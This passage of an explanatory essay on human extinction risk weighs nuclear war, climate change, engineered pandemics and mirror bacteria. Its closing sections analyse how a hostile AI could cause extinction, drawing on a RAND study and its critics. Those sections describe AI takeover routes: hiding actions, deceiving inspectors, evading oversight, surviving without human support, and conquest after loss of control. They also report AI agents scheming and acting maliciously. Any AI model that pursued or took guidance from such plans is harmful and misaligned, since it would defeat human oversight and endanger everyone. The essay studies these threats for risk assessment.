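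Flood basalts, a separate and much larger hazard, are outpourings of lava that can last for hundreds of thousands of years. Scientists have linked several of them to mass extinctions, but they begin only about once every 20 to 30 million years. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts close enough to destroy much of the ozone layer are even rarer.

### Nuclear war

Our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons, so the survival record puts no upper limit on the risk from them. A nuclear war is also much more likely than a large impact. The mathematician Martin Hellman estimates the chance at about 1 per cent a year, which implies about 54 per cent by 2100, although other estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. The risk of extinction from nuclear war therefore depends mainly on whether anyone would survive one.

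The blast, heat and immediate radiation would kill people around each target. Willis and colleagues report that Cold War models of all-out nuclear war between the superpowers often predicted hundreds of millions of prompt deaths. Such a war would be by far the worst event in human history, but most of the world's land would escape direct destruction.

Fallout, the radioactive material that settles after an explosion, travels much further. When a large weapon explodes at ground level, the fallout can kill unsheltered people across thousands of square miles. The danger is greatest in the first hours and days, so people who stay in a good shelter can avoid the worst of it. Using a 1976 estimate by the physicist Bernard Feld, Willis and colleagues calculate that it would take about 60,000 very powerful ground explosions to cover all of Earth's land with lethal fallout. The world's stockpiles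 peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and have since fallen to about 12,500. Most warheads at the peak were far less powerful than Feld's example, and people in good shelters could survive even 60,000 explosions of the size he considered.

Some fallout also spreads thinly around the world. Even a very large superpower war would give people an average dose of about a fiftieth of the lethal level, by the scaling that Willis and colleagues use. Many people would develop cancer, but this fallout could not kill the whole species.

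Smoke from a nuclear war could kill far more people than fallout by causing a nuclear winter. Burning cities produce soot, and the hot air rising from a large enough fire can carry it towards the stratosphere. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise further. Rain cannot wash them out at that height, so they may block sunlight for years. Temperatures and rainfall would fall and harvests would fail, even in countries that no weapon had hit.

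Xia and colleagues (2022) combined models of climate, crops, fisheries and trade to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Most of the deaths would occur far from the fighting.

These results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which modellers dispute. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predict that fires would produce less soot and lift less of it to great heights. Worst-case calculations assume that between 80 and 100 per cent of the soot rises high enough to affect the climate for years, whereas the work by Reisner's group implies about 6 per cent. Wagman and colleagues (2020) found that the outcome depended heavily on how much fuel the cities contained. With little to burn, the smoke stayed low and soon disappeared, but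 with more fuel it could reach the upper atmosphere and cool the planet for several years. Researchers cannot settle the question by experiment, and much of the evidence on firestorms comes from Hiroshima and Hamburg, which differ from modern cities.

Even the deadliest of these results, five billion deaths, falls well short of extinction, since it would leave about 3 billion of today's population alive. For nobody to survive, the famine would also have to kill everyone in countries with fisheries, large food stocks or farmland in the milder parts of the southern hemisphere. A model of average food supply leaves out much of the violence and disease that might follow, so it can't show that all these groups would survive. But it gives no reason to think that hunger would reach every one of them.

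Willis and colleagues also compare soot from a nuclear war with soot from the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Under worst-case assumptions about smoke, they find that an attack on every city with at least 10 million inhabitants would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, compared with 750 to 2,500 million tonnes after the impact. This comparison is of limited reassurance because a real war could burn many smaller cities. They acknowledge that, under the worst assumptions, attacking every city with more than a million people would produce an extinction-level amount of soot, but they consider it implausible that all those cities would burn in the worst possible way.

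Alan Robock, a leading nuclear winter researcher and co-author of the study by Xia's group, expects such a war to end civilisation but says that ["we probably couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way"]. His view carries particular weight because his side of the debate predicts the most soot.

Nuclear war might still cause human extinction in two ways. A government might build an arsenal specifically to kill everyone, which the strategist Herman Kahn called a "doomsday machine". Willis and colleagues think this is physically possible but very unlikely. The scientific consensus might also be wrong about some effect of nuclear war, and even a small chance of this could matter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in that year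 alone would have been at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the level that they are nearly certain the annual risk from natural hazards does not exceed. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and no model of nuclear winter supports it.

### Climate change

Climate change unfolds more slowly than a war or an impact. Heat, drought, floods and rising seas harm different places over decades, and people can respond by moving, changing crops or protecting their homes. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the risk of these effects directly killing everyone is very low. Warming makes some regions much more dangerous, but others remain cool enough for people to live and farm.

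To cause extinction directly, warming would probably have to make nearly the whole planet uninhabitable. Heat stress is the clearest way this could happen. Sweating stops cooling the body when the air is very hot and humid, and even a healthy person resting in the shade can then die within hours. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite research suggesting that 20°C of warming would make the planet largely uninhabitable for this reason, and a rough suggestion from 2009 that the chance of such warming was 1 per cent.

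That suggestion now looks too high. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has since narrowed its estimate of the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Willis and colleagues expect 2 to 3°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and put the chance of more than 4°C this century at less than 1 per cent. Warming could still exceed these estimates. In one model, the low clouds that shade large areas of ocean break up at a carbon dioxide concentration of about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and this adds another 8°C. The model's creators stress that the result is very uncertain.

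In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, and ten colleagues challenged the reassuring view. They called the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored" and did not accept that standard economic studies, which weigh average costs and benefits, deal with them properly. They also argued that looking only for direct deaths from heat or hunger misses much of the danger, because climate change can make other threats worse. For example, a drought that could never kill everyone might still help to start a war.

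In a reply later that year, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie warned against overstating catastrophic risks as well as understating them. They argued that much climate research already relies on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic outcomes were still plausible and neglected.

Both sides can be partly right. Many studies may assume extreme emissions to predict ordinary damage, such as lower crop yields, while very few examine how a society would fare if it suffered several kinds of damage at once. But a lack of research is a reason to be less certain, and does not by itself make extinction likely. Kemp's group did not describe how climate change could kill the last people in the coolest habitable regions. They make a stronger case that climate change could cause societies to collapse or contribute to other disasters than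 that it could cause extinction alone.

### How RAND rates the four hazards

Willis and colleagues reach sharply different conclusions about global catastrophe and human extinction.

| Hazard | Global catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | Global devastation from an object about 3 km across, roughly once in 10 million years | Expected after a 10 km impact without long preparation |
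| Supereruption | Hundreds of millions to billions of deaths, roughly once in 15,000 years | No clear judgement about humans |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and possibly billions of indirect ones | Unlikely unless someone designs and uses weapons for that purpose |
| Climate change | Possible worldwide if warming exceeds 4°C | A "low, but not zero" chance of a threat to civilisation or human existence |

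The climate judgement combines the end of civilisation with the end of the species, so it does not show how likely extinction is on its own. The nuclear judgement is clearer, but it appears in two versions. The summary at the front of the assessment lists human extinction as a possible result of the ecological damage from nuclear war. The chapter on nuclear war adds that someone would have to design and use the weapons to cause extinction. The chapter is the better guide because it contains the calculations about fallout and soot.

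It also collects other people's estimates of the chance that nuclear war will cause human extinction by 2100, which range from 0.074 to 1 per cent. These are personal judgements, and they are hard to reconcile with the chapter's conclusion that no plausible use of past or present arsenals could kill everyone. They make more sense if they allow for future arsenals or for effects that scientists have missed. Willis and colleagues do not rule out either, and warn that global stockpiles are growing again after decades of reductions.

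## Disease and engineered pathogens

Disease is a more plausible threat to scattered survivors than an eruption or an impact because it multiplies in every person it infects. One sick traveller can carry it at full strength to a village on the far side of the world, whereas the soot and fallout from a nuclear war thin out as they spread.

To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach isolated groups, including those that cut off all contact when they heard about it. It would also have to kill even the few people with genetic resistance and overcome everything people did in response, from staying at home to developing treatments and vaccines. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, accept these as good reasons to think extinction by disease is unlikely, but argue for spending more to prevent it.

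Epidemics also tend to end before they have infected everyone. An epidemic grows only while each case causes more than one new case on average, and that number falls as the people nearby die, become immune or stay at home. In the simplest textbook model, the share of people who escape infection, s, satisfies

s = e^(−R(1 − s)),

where R is the number of people that each case infects at the start. If R is 3, about 6 per cent of people escape, or roughly 490 million. The share falls quickly for more contagious diseases. But the model assumes that everyone mixes freely and that nobody changes their behaviour, so it leaves out remote islands and frightened people, who would raise the number of survivors.

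Natural selection also often works against the most dangerous combination of traits, because a pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, no existing disease combines the worst levels of contagion, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, but each of these exists separately. Without treatment, rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and the 1918 influenza reached almost every human community. They worry that biotechnology could bring such traits together. Their examples show that each trait is possible by itself, but not that one organism could have them all.

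### Extinctions and pandemics in the past

Disease rarely wipes out a species. Most recorded cases involve amphibians. Millett and Snyder-Beattie name only one mammal, a rat species on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean that died out after ships brought in a new disease. These rats lived nowhere else, whereas humans live on every continent and can understand what is killing them. The record may be incomplete, because disease leaves few traces in fossils, but it gives no sign that widespread mammals often die out this way.

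Pandemics have killed large shares of human populations. The sixth-century Plague of Justinian killed an estimated 25 million people, more than 10 per cent of the world's population. The Black Death killed more than a quarter of Europeans. The losses were worse when Europeans brought several unfamiliar diseases to the Americas. The Massachusett people lost 86 per cent of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95 per cent and the Western Abenaki 98 per cent.

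These last figures measure how far each population fell, so they may include people who fled or died of hunger and violence. They are still the best evidence that disease can kill nearly everyone in a community. A 98 per cent loss worldwide today would leave about 164 million people, more than the population of Russia.

Populations have usually recovered from such losses, though sometimes slowly. Europe took roughly two centuries to regain the population it had before the Black Death, partly because plague kept returning. Abenaki communities still exist in Quebec and New England. But the survivors in these cases could still trade with other societies or join them, because the disease had not killed most people everywhere at once. Survivors of a pandemic do have an advantage over survivors of a nuclear winter, because disease leaves fields, tools, buildings and the climate intact.

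### How Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the probability of extinction by disease to judge whether preventing it would be a good use of public money. They had no past cases to count, so they used three separate methods and described the results as initial guesses, useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The median estimate was 0.05 per cent for human extinction from a natural pandemic and 2 per cent for extinction from an engineered one. The survey asked directly about extinction, but the organisers did not check how good the participants were at estimating probabilities, or whether those who answered were more worried than those who did not.

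The second method started with laboratory accidents. A risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had put the annual chance that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gave an annual chance of a pandemic of between 0.016 and 0.8 per cent.

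They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, which here included the permanent collapse of civilisation. The annual risk is therefore

0.00016 × 0.0001 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸

at the low end and 8 × 10⁻⁷ at the high end. They call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and very conservative. It is also the conditional probability that sceptics and worried researchers disagree about, so the calculation cannot settle their dispute.

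The third method used the sizes of past attacks and wars. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event kills at least x people is

P(at least x deaths) = x^(−α).

For chemical and biological terrorism, earlier research had put α at about 0.5. At that value, an attack that kills at least 100 people is a tenth as likely as one that kills at least one. Extended to five billion deaths, the formula gives a probability of about 0.000014 per attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that an attack this deadly would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society.

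For war, α is about 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10 per cent chance that biological weapons would cause the deaths in such an extreme war, and a 10 per cent chance that extinction would follow if they did.

| Basis of the estimate | Annual risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemic | Not given | 2 per cent by 2100 |
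| Laboratory research and its misuse | 1 in 62.5 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law for terrorism | About 1 in 700,000 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law for war | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The power-law results depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest terrorist attack that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention in this calculation, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, harmed thousands of people, and five billion is about a million times more. Data on small attacks cannot show whether the pattern continues that far. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Gryphon Scientific recorded between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone. Counting only that attack would lower the terrorism estimate by a factor of about 40.

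The results could also be too low. Both the laboratory and power-law methods rely on past research, attacks and wars, so they leave out future advances that might make dangerous biotechnology cheaper and more powerful. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider such advances the main source of future risk.

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are much closer to the survey's. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. The estimate for natural pandemics is consistent with humanity's survival so far, which makes a natural extinction risk above about 1 in 870 a century unlikely. The estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 200 times the highest century-long estimate from the laboratory and power-law methods. Part of this gap could exist because Ord's figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction.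 Most of it probably comes from his view of what biotechnology will be able to do, which cannot be inferred from past attacks.

### Thorstad's criticism

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks estimates like these lack support. In *David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he said he had looked for a detailed argument that a pandemic could cause an existential catastrophe but found none. When he asked for one, people told him it was an information hazard, meaning that sharing it would be dangerous. He also considers the Christmas Island rat a very poor precedent for humans, who are far more numerous and widespread, can make vaccines and can shelter in submarines.

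Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who claim that disease could kill off a species as widespread as ours. The claim is surprising, so they need good evidence for it, and without that he thinks the probability should stay low. He doesn't deny that pandemics matter, and he credits effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, with warning about them before COVID-19.

He also questions whether anyone capable of making such a weapon would want to kill everyone. Ord presents Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted to destroy humanity, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, calls this false. He cites a book by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, which says the cult's leader expected to survive Armageddon with a small band of followers and rebuild the world. Its doctors planned to preserve medical knowledge for that purpose.

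A group that wants to kill everyone else and survive has a harder task than one that wants to kill everyone, itself included, because it needs protection that nobody else can use. Thorstad argues that other people could probably use most of the same protections, such as a remote island or a vaccine. But a group might try anyway, wrongly believing that it would survive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also quote an environmental group, the Gaia Liberation Front, that openly called for human extinction. So the motive exists, although they agree that no such group has yet had the means to cause a catastrophe.

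Governments have had far more resources. The Soviet Union ran biological weapons programmes for most of the period from 1920 to 1992, including nearly twenty years after it signed the treaty that banned them. It developed agents more dangerous than their natural forms, but none is known to have been capable of causing human extinction. Sceptics take this as evidence that extinction is hard to achieve, because few terrorists could match the Soviet state's money, staff and time. Yet there is no evidence that any state programme was trying to cause extinction. The Soviet experience is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to make reliable weapons than of what a programme with that aim could achieve.

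Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, argue that biological weapons may be harder to make than they look because laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Synthetic biology aims to make living things easier to engineer, and many policy reports conclude that terrorists will soon be able to use it. Jefferson and colleagues reply with a comparison to aircraft construction, in which manufacturers use standard, well-understood parts, but this does not mean that anyone could build a plane at home.

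Jefferson and colleagues draw their evidence partly from amateurs and students. Teams in an international student competition had help from senior scientists but still repeated many failed experiments. Members of an amateur laboratory in Manchester found that the hardest part of one basic exercise was handling a tiny amount of liquid, a skill that had taken experienced people weeks to learn. Jefferson and colleagues also cite studies of the American and Soviet weapons programmes that found similar obstacles. They say they are not denying the threat. Most of their examples involve untrained people, so their argument is weaker when applied to a government or a team of experienced scientists.

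### Reasons to expect worse than the past

Past pandemics set no upper limit on the harm an engineered one could do. Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce and spread, regardless of the harm to their hosts, whereas a person could deliberately make a pathogen more harmful. Humanity's survival so far sets no limit either, as with nuclear war. We therefore can't conclude that engineered extinction is unlikely just because natural extinction is. This doesn't settle whether anyone could overcome all the obstacles.

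The number of people able to cause harm may also be growing. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson argued in 2020 that disgruntled students and amateur biologists each pose little danger but could together account for most of the risk from misuse. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 people each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 1 per cent. With 100,000 such people, it would be about 63 per cent.

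Montague (2023) replies that the most dangerous kind of agent would need a large research programme, which intelligence agencies could detect. If so, the number of amateurs matters much less than the number of governments and well-funded groups. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports a similar view from professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who consider biological weapons difficult to make.

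The spread of skills raises the probability of a pandemic more clearly than it raises the probability that a pandemic, if one occurs, will cause extinction. If a hundred times as many people could release an ordinary pathogen, outbreaks would be more common, but each would still leave survivors. Extinction becomes more likely only if some of these people can also make a much worse pathogen.

Artificial intelligence could help them do so, though the evidence is mixed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a trial from early 2026 in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks, some with a chatbot from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Between 5 and 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbot made no significant difference. Yet on a test of practical virology troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent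 of the expert virologists who took it. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people with AI assistance than about novices. They also doubted that even the best virologists could yet design a lethal, highly contagious pathogen that would spread unnoticed.

Researchers who give high estimates may have evidence they will not publish, because a detailed account of how a disease could kill everyone might help someone carry it out. This is a reasonable explanation for why no such account is available. But outsiders cannot check evidence they have not seen, so secrecy does not give them a reason to raise their own estimates very far.

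Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that an uncertain model is no reason for comfort when the risk it gives is tiny. Take the highest result of their laboratory method, 1 in 12,500 a century, and suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the method is badly wrong and Ord's 1 in 30 is right. The combined risk is

0.99 × 0.00008 + 0.01 × 0.033 ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,400, which is five times the original figure. Most of this risk comes from the small chance that the model is wrong. The reasoning is sound, but someone still has to justify the 1 per cent and the 1 in 30, so it does not fully answer Thorstad's request for evidence.

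### Mirror bacteria

Most of the arguments so far depend on the disease passing from person to person. A group can survive such a disease by avoiding everyone else until the last infected person has died or recovered. Avoiding other people might not protect a group from mirror bacteria.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape much of the immune defence of humans, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise many threats by their molecular shape. The viruses and other organisms that normally limit bacterial populations might also fail to attack them.

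If that is right, mirror bacteria could persist and multiply in soil, water and dust. People could then catch a fatal infection from their surroundings without contact with another person. The risk of infection would remain after the last victims died, and people who left a bunker after a year could find the land outside more dangerous than when they went in. Islands and remote forests would be safe only until wind, water, animals or visitors carried the bacteria there.

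This weakens both of the refuge argument's main supports. The groups' fates would no longer be independent, because the same contamination could reach all of them, and the danger might never pass. A lasting threat can kill everyone even in a large number of separate refuges. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 isolated groups each face an independent 5 per cent chance of dying out every year, and that survivors found no new groups. If the danger ends after ten years, each group has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and at least one is practically certain to survive. If the danger lasts a century, each group's chance falls to 0.6 per cent, and there is about a 55 per cent chance that all of them die out.

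The scientists who issued the warning, some of whom had once hoped to create mirror cells, thought that doing so would probably take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines. One reader of the Roots of Progress newsletter praised the article for clearly distinguishing these molecules from mirror cells and for proposing research on countermeasures.

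Many scientists accepted the main recommendation. They discussed the risks at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Deciding how much related research to restrict was harder, because better methods for making mirror-image molecules could be useful in medicine but might also make it easier to build a complete mirror cell.

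Others thought the alarm was premature. The Connected Ideas Project's *The Mirror Life Problem* recalls earlier predictions that synthetic biology would put pandemic pathogens within almost anyone's reach, and its host was not ready to join the panic. Failed predictions are a good reason to examine a new one carefully, but they don't show that the biological reasoning behind it is wrong. That reasoning does have gaps, because nobody knows how well mirror bacteria would find food outside a laboratory or how strongly human immune systems would respond to them. Researchers can study parts of these questions with mirror-image molecules, but they cannot safely test the complete organism.

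Some biosecurity planners once expected that surviving mirror bacteria would take something like spacesuits and airlocks, but they now think existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household. A refuge could then be an ordinary building with clean air. Its occupants would still need safe food, water and replacement filters, perhaps for generations. A functioning industrial society could provide these much more easily than an isolated group of survivors, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether people prepared in time.

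### Direct and indirect routes

A disease causes extinction directly if infection itself kills the last people. Mirror bacteria are one of the few proposed examples. Even some specialists who work to prevent biological catastrophe have come to think direct extinction is unlikely. They believe most existential biological risk is indirect, meaning that a disease contributes to a catastrophe without killing everyone.

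One such route is unrecoverable collapse. This would take far fewer deaths than extinction, and the disease would not have to reach every island. But the survivors would have to fail permanently to rebuild, despite inheriting farmland, libraries, machines and a normal climate. Europe's recovery after the Black Death is only weak evidence against this, because medieval farming depended much less on specialists and long supply chains than modern industry does. Millett and Snyder-Beattie already rely on an indirect route in their power-law estimates, since they assume, without giving evidence, that one in ten of the attacks and biological wars that kill more than five billion people eventually leads to extinction.

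A disease could also attack crops and might cause a terrible famine, but crop diseases usually spread slowly, and farmers grow many different plants. In an emergency, factories could make food from natural gas, enough by one estimate to feed hundreds of millions of people. An attack on the planet's habitability is even less plausible. If all photosynthesis stopped, the air would still hold enough oxygen for more than a thousand years, although people would run out of food long before then.

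In another indirect route, a hostile AI system uses disease as one of several weapons in an attempt to take control. The pathogen might only have to weaken governments until they could no longer resist, rather than kill everyone, and this could lead to permanent disempowerment. If the system's goal were extinction, it could also search for any survivors.

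## Deliberate extinction by an AI system

A hostile AI system could look for the survivors of its first attack and attack them again by other means. A volcanic eruption, by contrast, ends whether or not it has killed everyone, and any survivors can start again. A human army could also pursue survivors, but its own soldiers would still be alive at the end, so humanity would not be extinct.

Repeated attacks weaken the argument that many separate groups are hard to eliminate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups are in hiding and that an adversary has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding and killing any one of them. If these chances are independent, a given group has about a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping for 50 years. The probability that the adversary has killed all 100 by then is

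(1 − 0.9^50)^100 ≈ 0.60.

The probability rises to 99.7 per cent after a century. More groups help little. With 1,000 groups, the probability would reach 60 per cent after about 72 years instead of 50.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because the groups that are easiest to find would die first. Suppose that ten of the 100 groups hide so well that the adversary has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding each one in a given year. At least one of those ten would almost certainly survive the century, and the chance that at least one would survive 1,000 years is 99 per cent. So an adversary makes extinction much more likely only if it can search even the best hiding places or keep searching for a very long time.

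### RAND's study

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer describes in Scientific American. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively cause human extinction. One such scenario would refute it, but a scenario that only might kill everyone would not.

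They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only complete extinction as success. They also assumed that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, which is cautious, since some estimates of the minimum viable population are in the low hundreds.

They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly see them as existential threats. Their conclusions therefore don't cover technologies that don't exist yet, or ways of killing people that need no special technology.

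Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. The team imagined an AI system that could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, and still expected some people to survive the ash and fallout, for much the same reasons RAND gave in 2024 when it assessed nuclear war between governments. An AI system might make nuclear war more likely, but the warheads would do the same damage whoever launched them.

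Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably be made to kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI system could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the system would have to infect or kill another way. The full study's conclusion is less certain than the article's. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes the study's finding that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. The caution seems right, since the specialists Transformer interviewed doubted that anyone could yet design even one such pathogen.

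If an AI system sped up ordinary climate change, people could survive by moving to cooler places, even to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer and his colleagues calculate that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

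According to The Sociable, the study calls this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis. It also says that AI's role is unclear, since a government could in principle do the same thing without it. People might survive in cooled, sealed shelters, at least for a while, on a planet too hot to live on outdoors, and in the public account Vermeer does not explain how they would die.

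The team concluded that extinction by any of these means would be extremely difficult to achieve and could not happen by accident. They mostly considered the three technologies separately, but acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them, and that a population reduced by one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next, including a natural one. A study that considers one technology at a time will therefore tend to understate what a determined adversary could do.

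Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent warming gases, monitoring more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would also reduce the danger from human adversaries. But his case against a shutdown depends on how he weighs AI's benefits against its risks, a judgement that calculations about ash and gases cannot settle.

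### The four capabilities

The team concluded that an AI system could succeed in causing human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the necessary physical systems, could persuade people and hide its actions, and could continue without human support.

No existing AI system appears to have all the capabilities it would need to cause human extinction deliberately. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. However, systems are improving so quickly that this judgement could be out of date within months.

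A person could give an AI system the objective by telling it to end humanity. The system would then have to pursue that objective for years, including after the person had died. An AI system might also acquire the objective without anyone intending it. Axios reports that experts generally agree that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT are not plotting to end the world. It also reports that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. These incidents suggest that agents can cause harm nobody asked for, but they are weak evidence of an aim as ambitious and persistent as killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose October 2026 preprint analyses how AI could contribute to extinction, warn that testing whether a system can do something dangerous is different from testing whether it tends to do it.

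An AI system's control of physical systems depends partly on what people connect it to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two copies of the same model can pose very different risks if one runs in an isolated test and the other can use tools and communicate with the outside world. Some AI systems can already carry out long sequences of actions with software tools, though success in one setting does not guarantee it in another. Acting in the physical world is harder. In the RAND study's pathogen scenario, the system needs either human helpers or robots that can do a wide range of jobs. A separate RAND publication describes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

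An AI system could get human help without persuading anyone to support extinction, by paying people to do ordinary jobs and hiding the jobs' combined purpose. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI capable of scheming and deception. But a system that can fool one user or pass one safety test may be far from able to run a worldwide project in secret. To make hundreds of millions of tonnes of a dangerous gas, it would have to deceive suppliers, inspectors and the scientists who monitor the atmosphere, probably for years.

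Of the capabilities an AI system would need to cause extinction, the ability to keep operating without people looks the furthest away. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people run the mines, factories and power stations that provide them. The RAND study concluded that this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI system that attacked too early would disable itself before it could find the last survivors. But it could wait, and it might not have to build a replacement workforce in secret, because companies already have good commercial reasons to automate factories and power stations.

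It is tempting to estimate the chance of each capability and multiply the four together. That would be a mistake if one cause could produce several of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone builds a system of very great general ability, which would have an independent 80 per cent chance of each capability, and that no other system could have any of them. Each capability then has an 8 per cent chance overall. Multiplying 8 per cent by itself four times gives about 1 in 24,000, but the correct answer is

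0.10 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 per cent, a thousand times higher. The objective fits this pattern least well, because a system could be extremely able without wanting anyone dead. The other three may well arrive together.

### Extinction after loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that the RAND study had missed the most important route, conquest. It argued that conquerors overcome enough of the opposition to make the rest give up, and seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. It cited the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender.

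An AI system that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory thought such a system might not need much force, because it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media or steal money and hire people. The Observatory also saw no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and warming, and called the study's main conclusion "vastly overconfident". It did welcome the study's focus on AI's capabilities instead of its possible goals.

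An adversary with unlimited time is much more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, the adversary had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of finding each of the ten best-hidden groups. The chance that it has killed all ten is about 1 per cent after 1,000 years, but 93 per cent after 5,000. A system that ruled the whole planet could also stop people from hiding. It would no longer have to conceal a vast industrial project, and it could keep people working until machines could replace them. Several of the obstacles that RAND identified would therefore become much smaller.

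The Dutch example is better evidence that control can require few resources than that control would lead to extinction. Germany had already invaded with an army, and it lost control of the Netherlands five years later. In a discussion of the reply, one person argued that mass killing is easy for anyone who already rules a population, citing past genocides. But those genocides depended on large numbers of people who expected to survive. An AI system that used people to kill other people would eventually have to kill its helpers too, and it would need another way to do that.

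Another participant thought that the reply had changed the question, because loss of control doesn't make nuclear weapons more capable of killing everyone, and that a critic should begin with a strategy RAND had overlooked. The Observatory admits that its account is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. Some people who give high estimates think they can predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about, but they still need a method that others can check. RAND covers only a few scenarios, but anyone can test its numbers, which isn't possible with a claim of extinction "by any means".

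A possible alternative is to look for warning signs instead of complete scenarios. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems in *The Ecology of AI Risk*. Alvin Moon, a co-author, also worked on the extinction study. Such indicators might show that a danger was growing before anyone could describe how it would end, but they would not by themselves give a probability of extinction.

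The reply also does not explain why a system that had already won would want to kill everyone. Once people could no longer threaten it, the system would lose one obvious motive for killing them, and it might leave them alive but powerless.

### Extinction as a side effect

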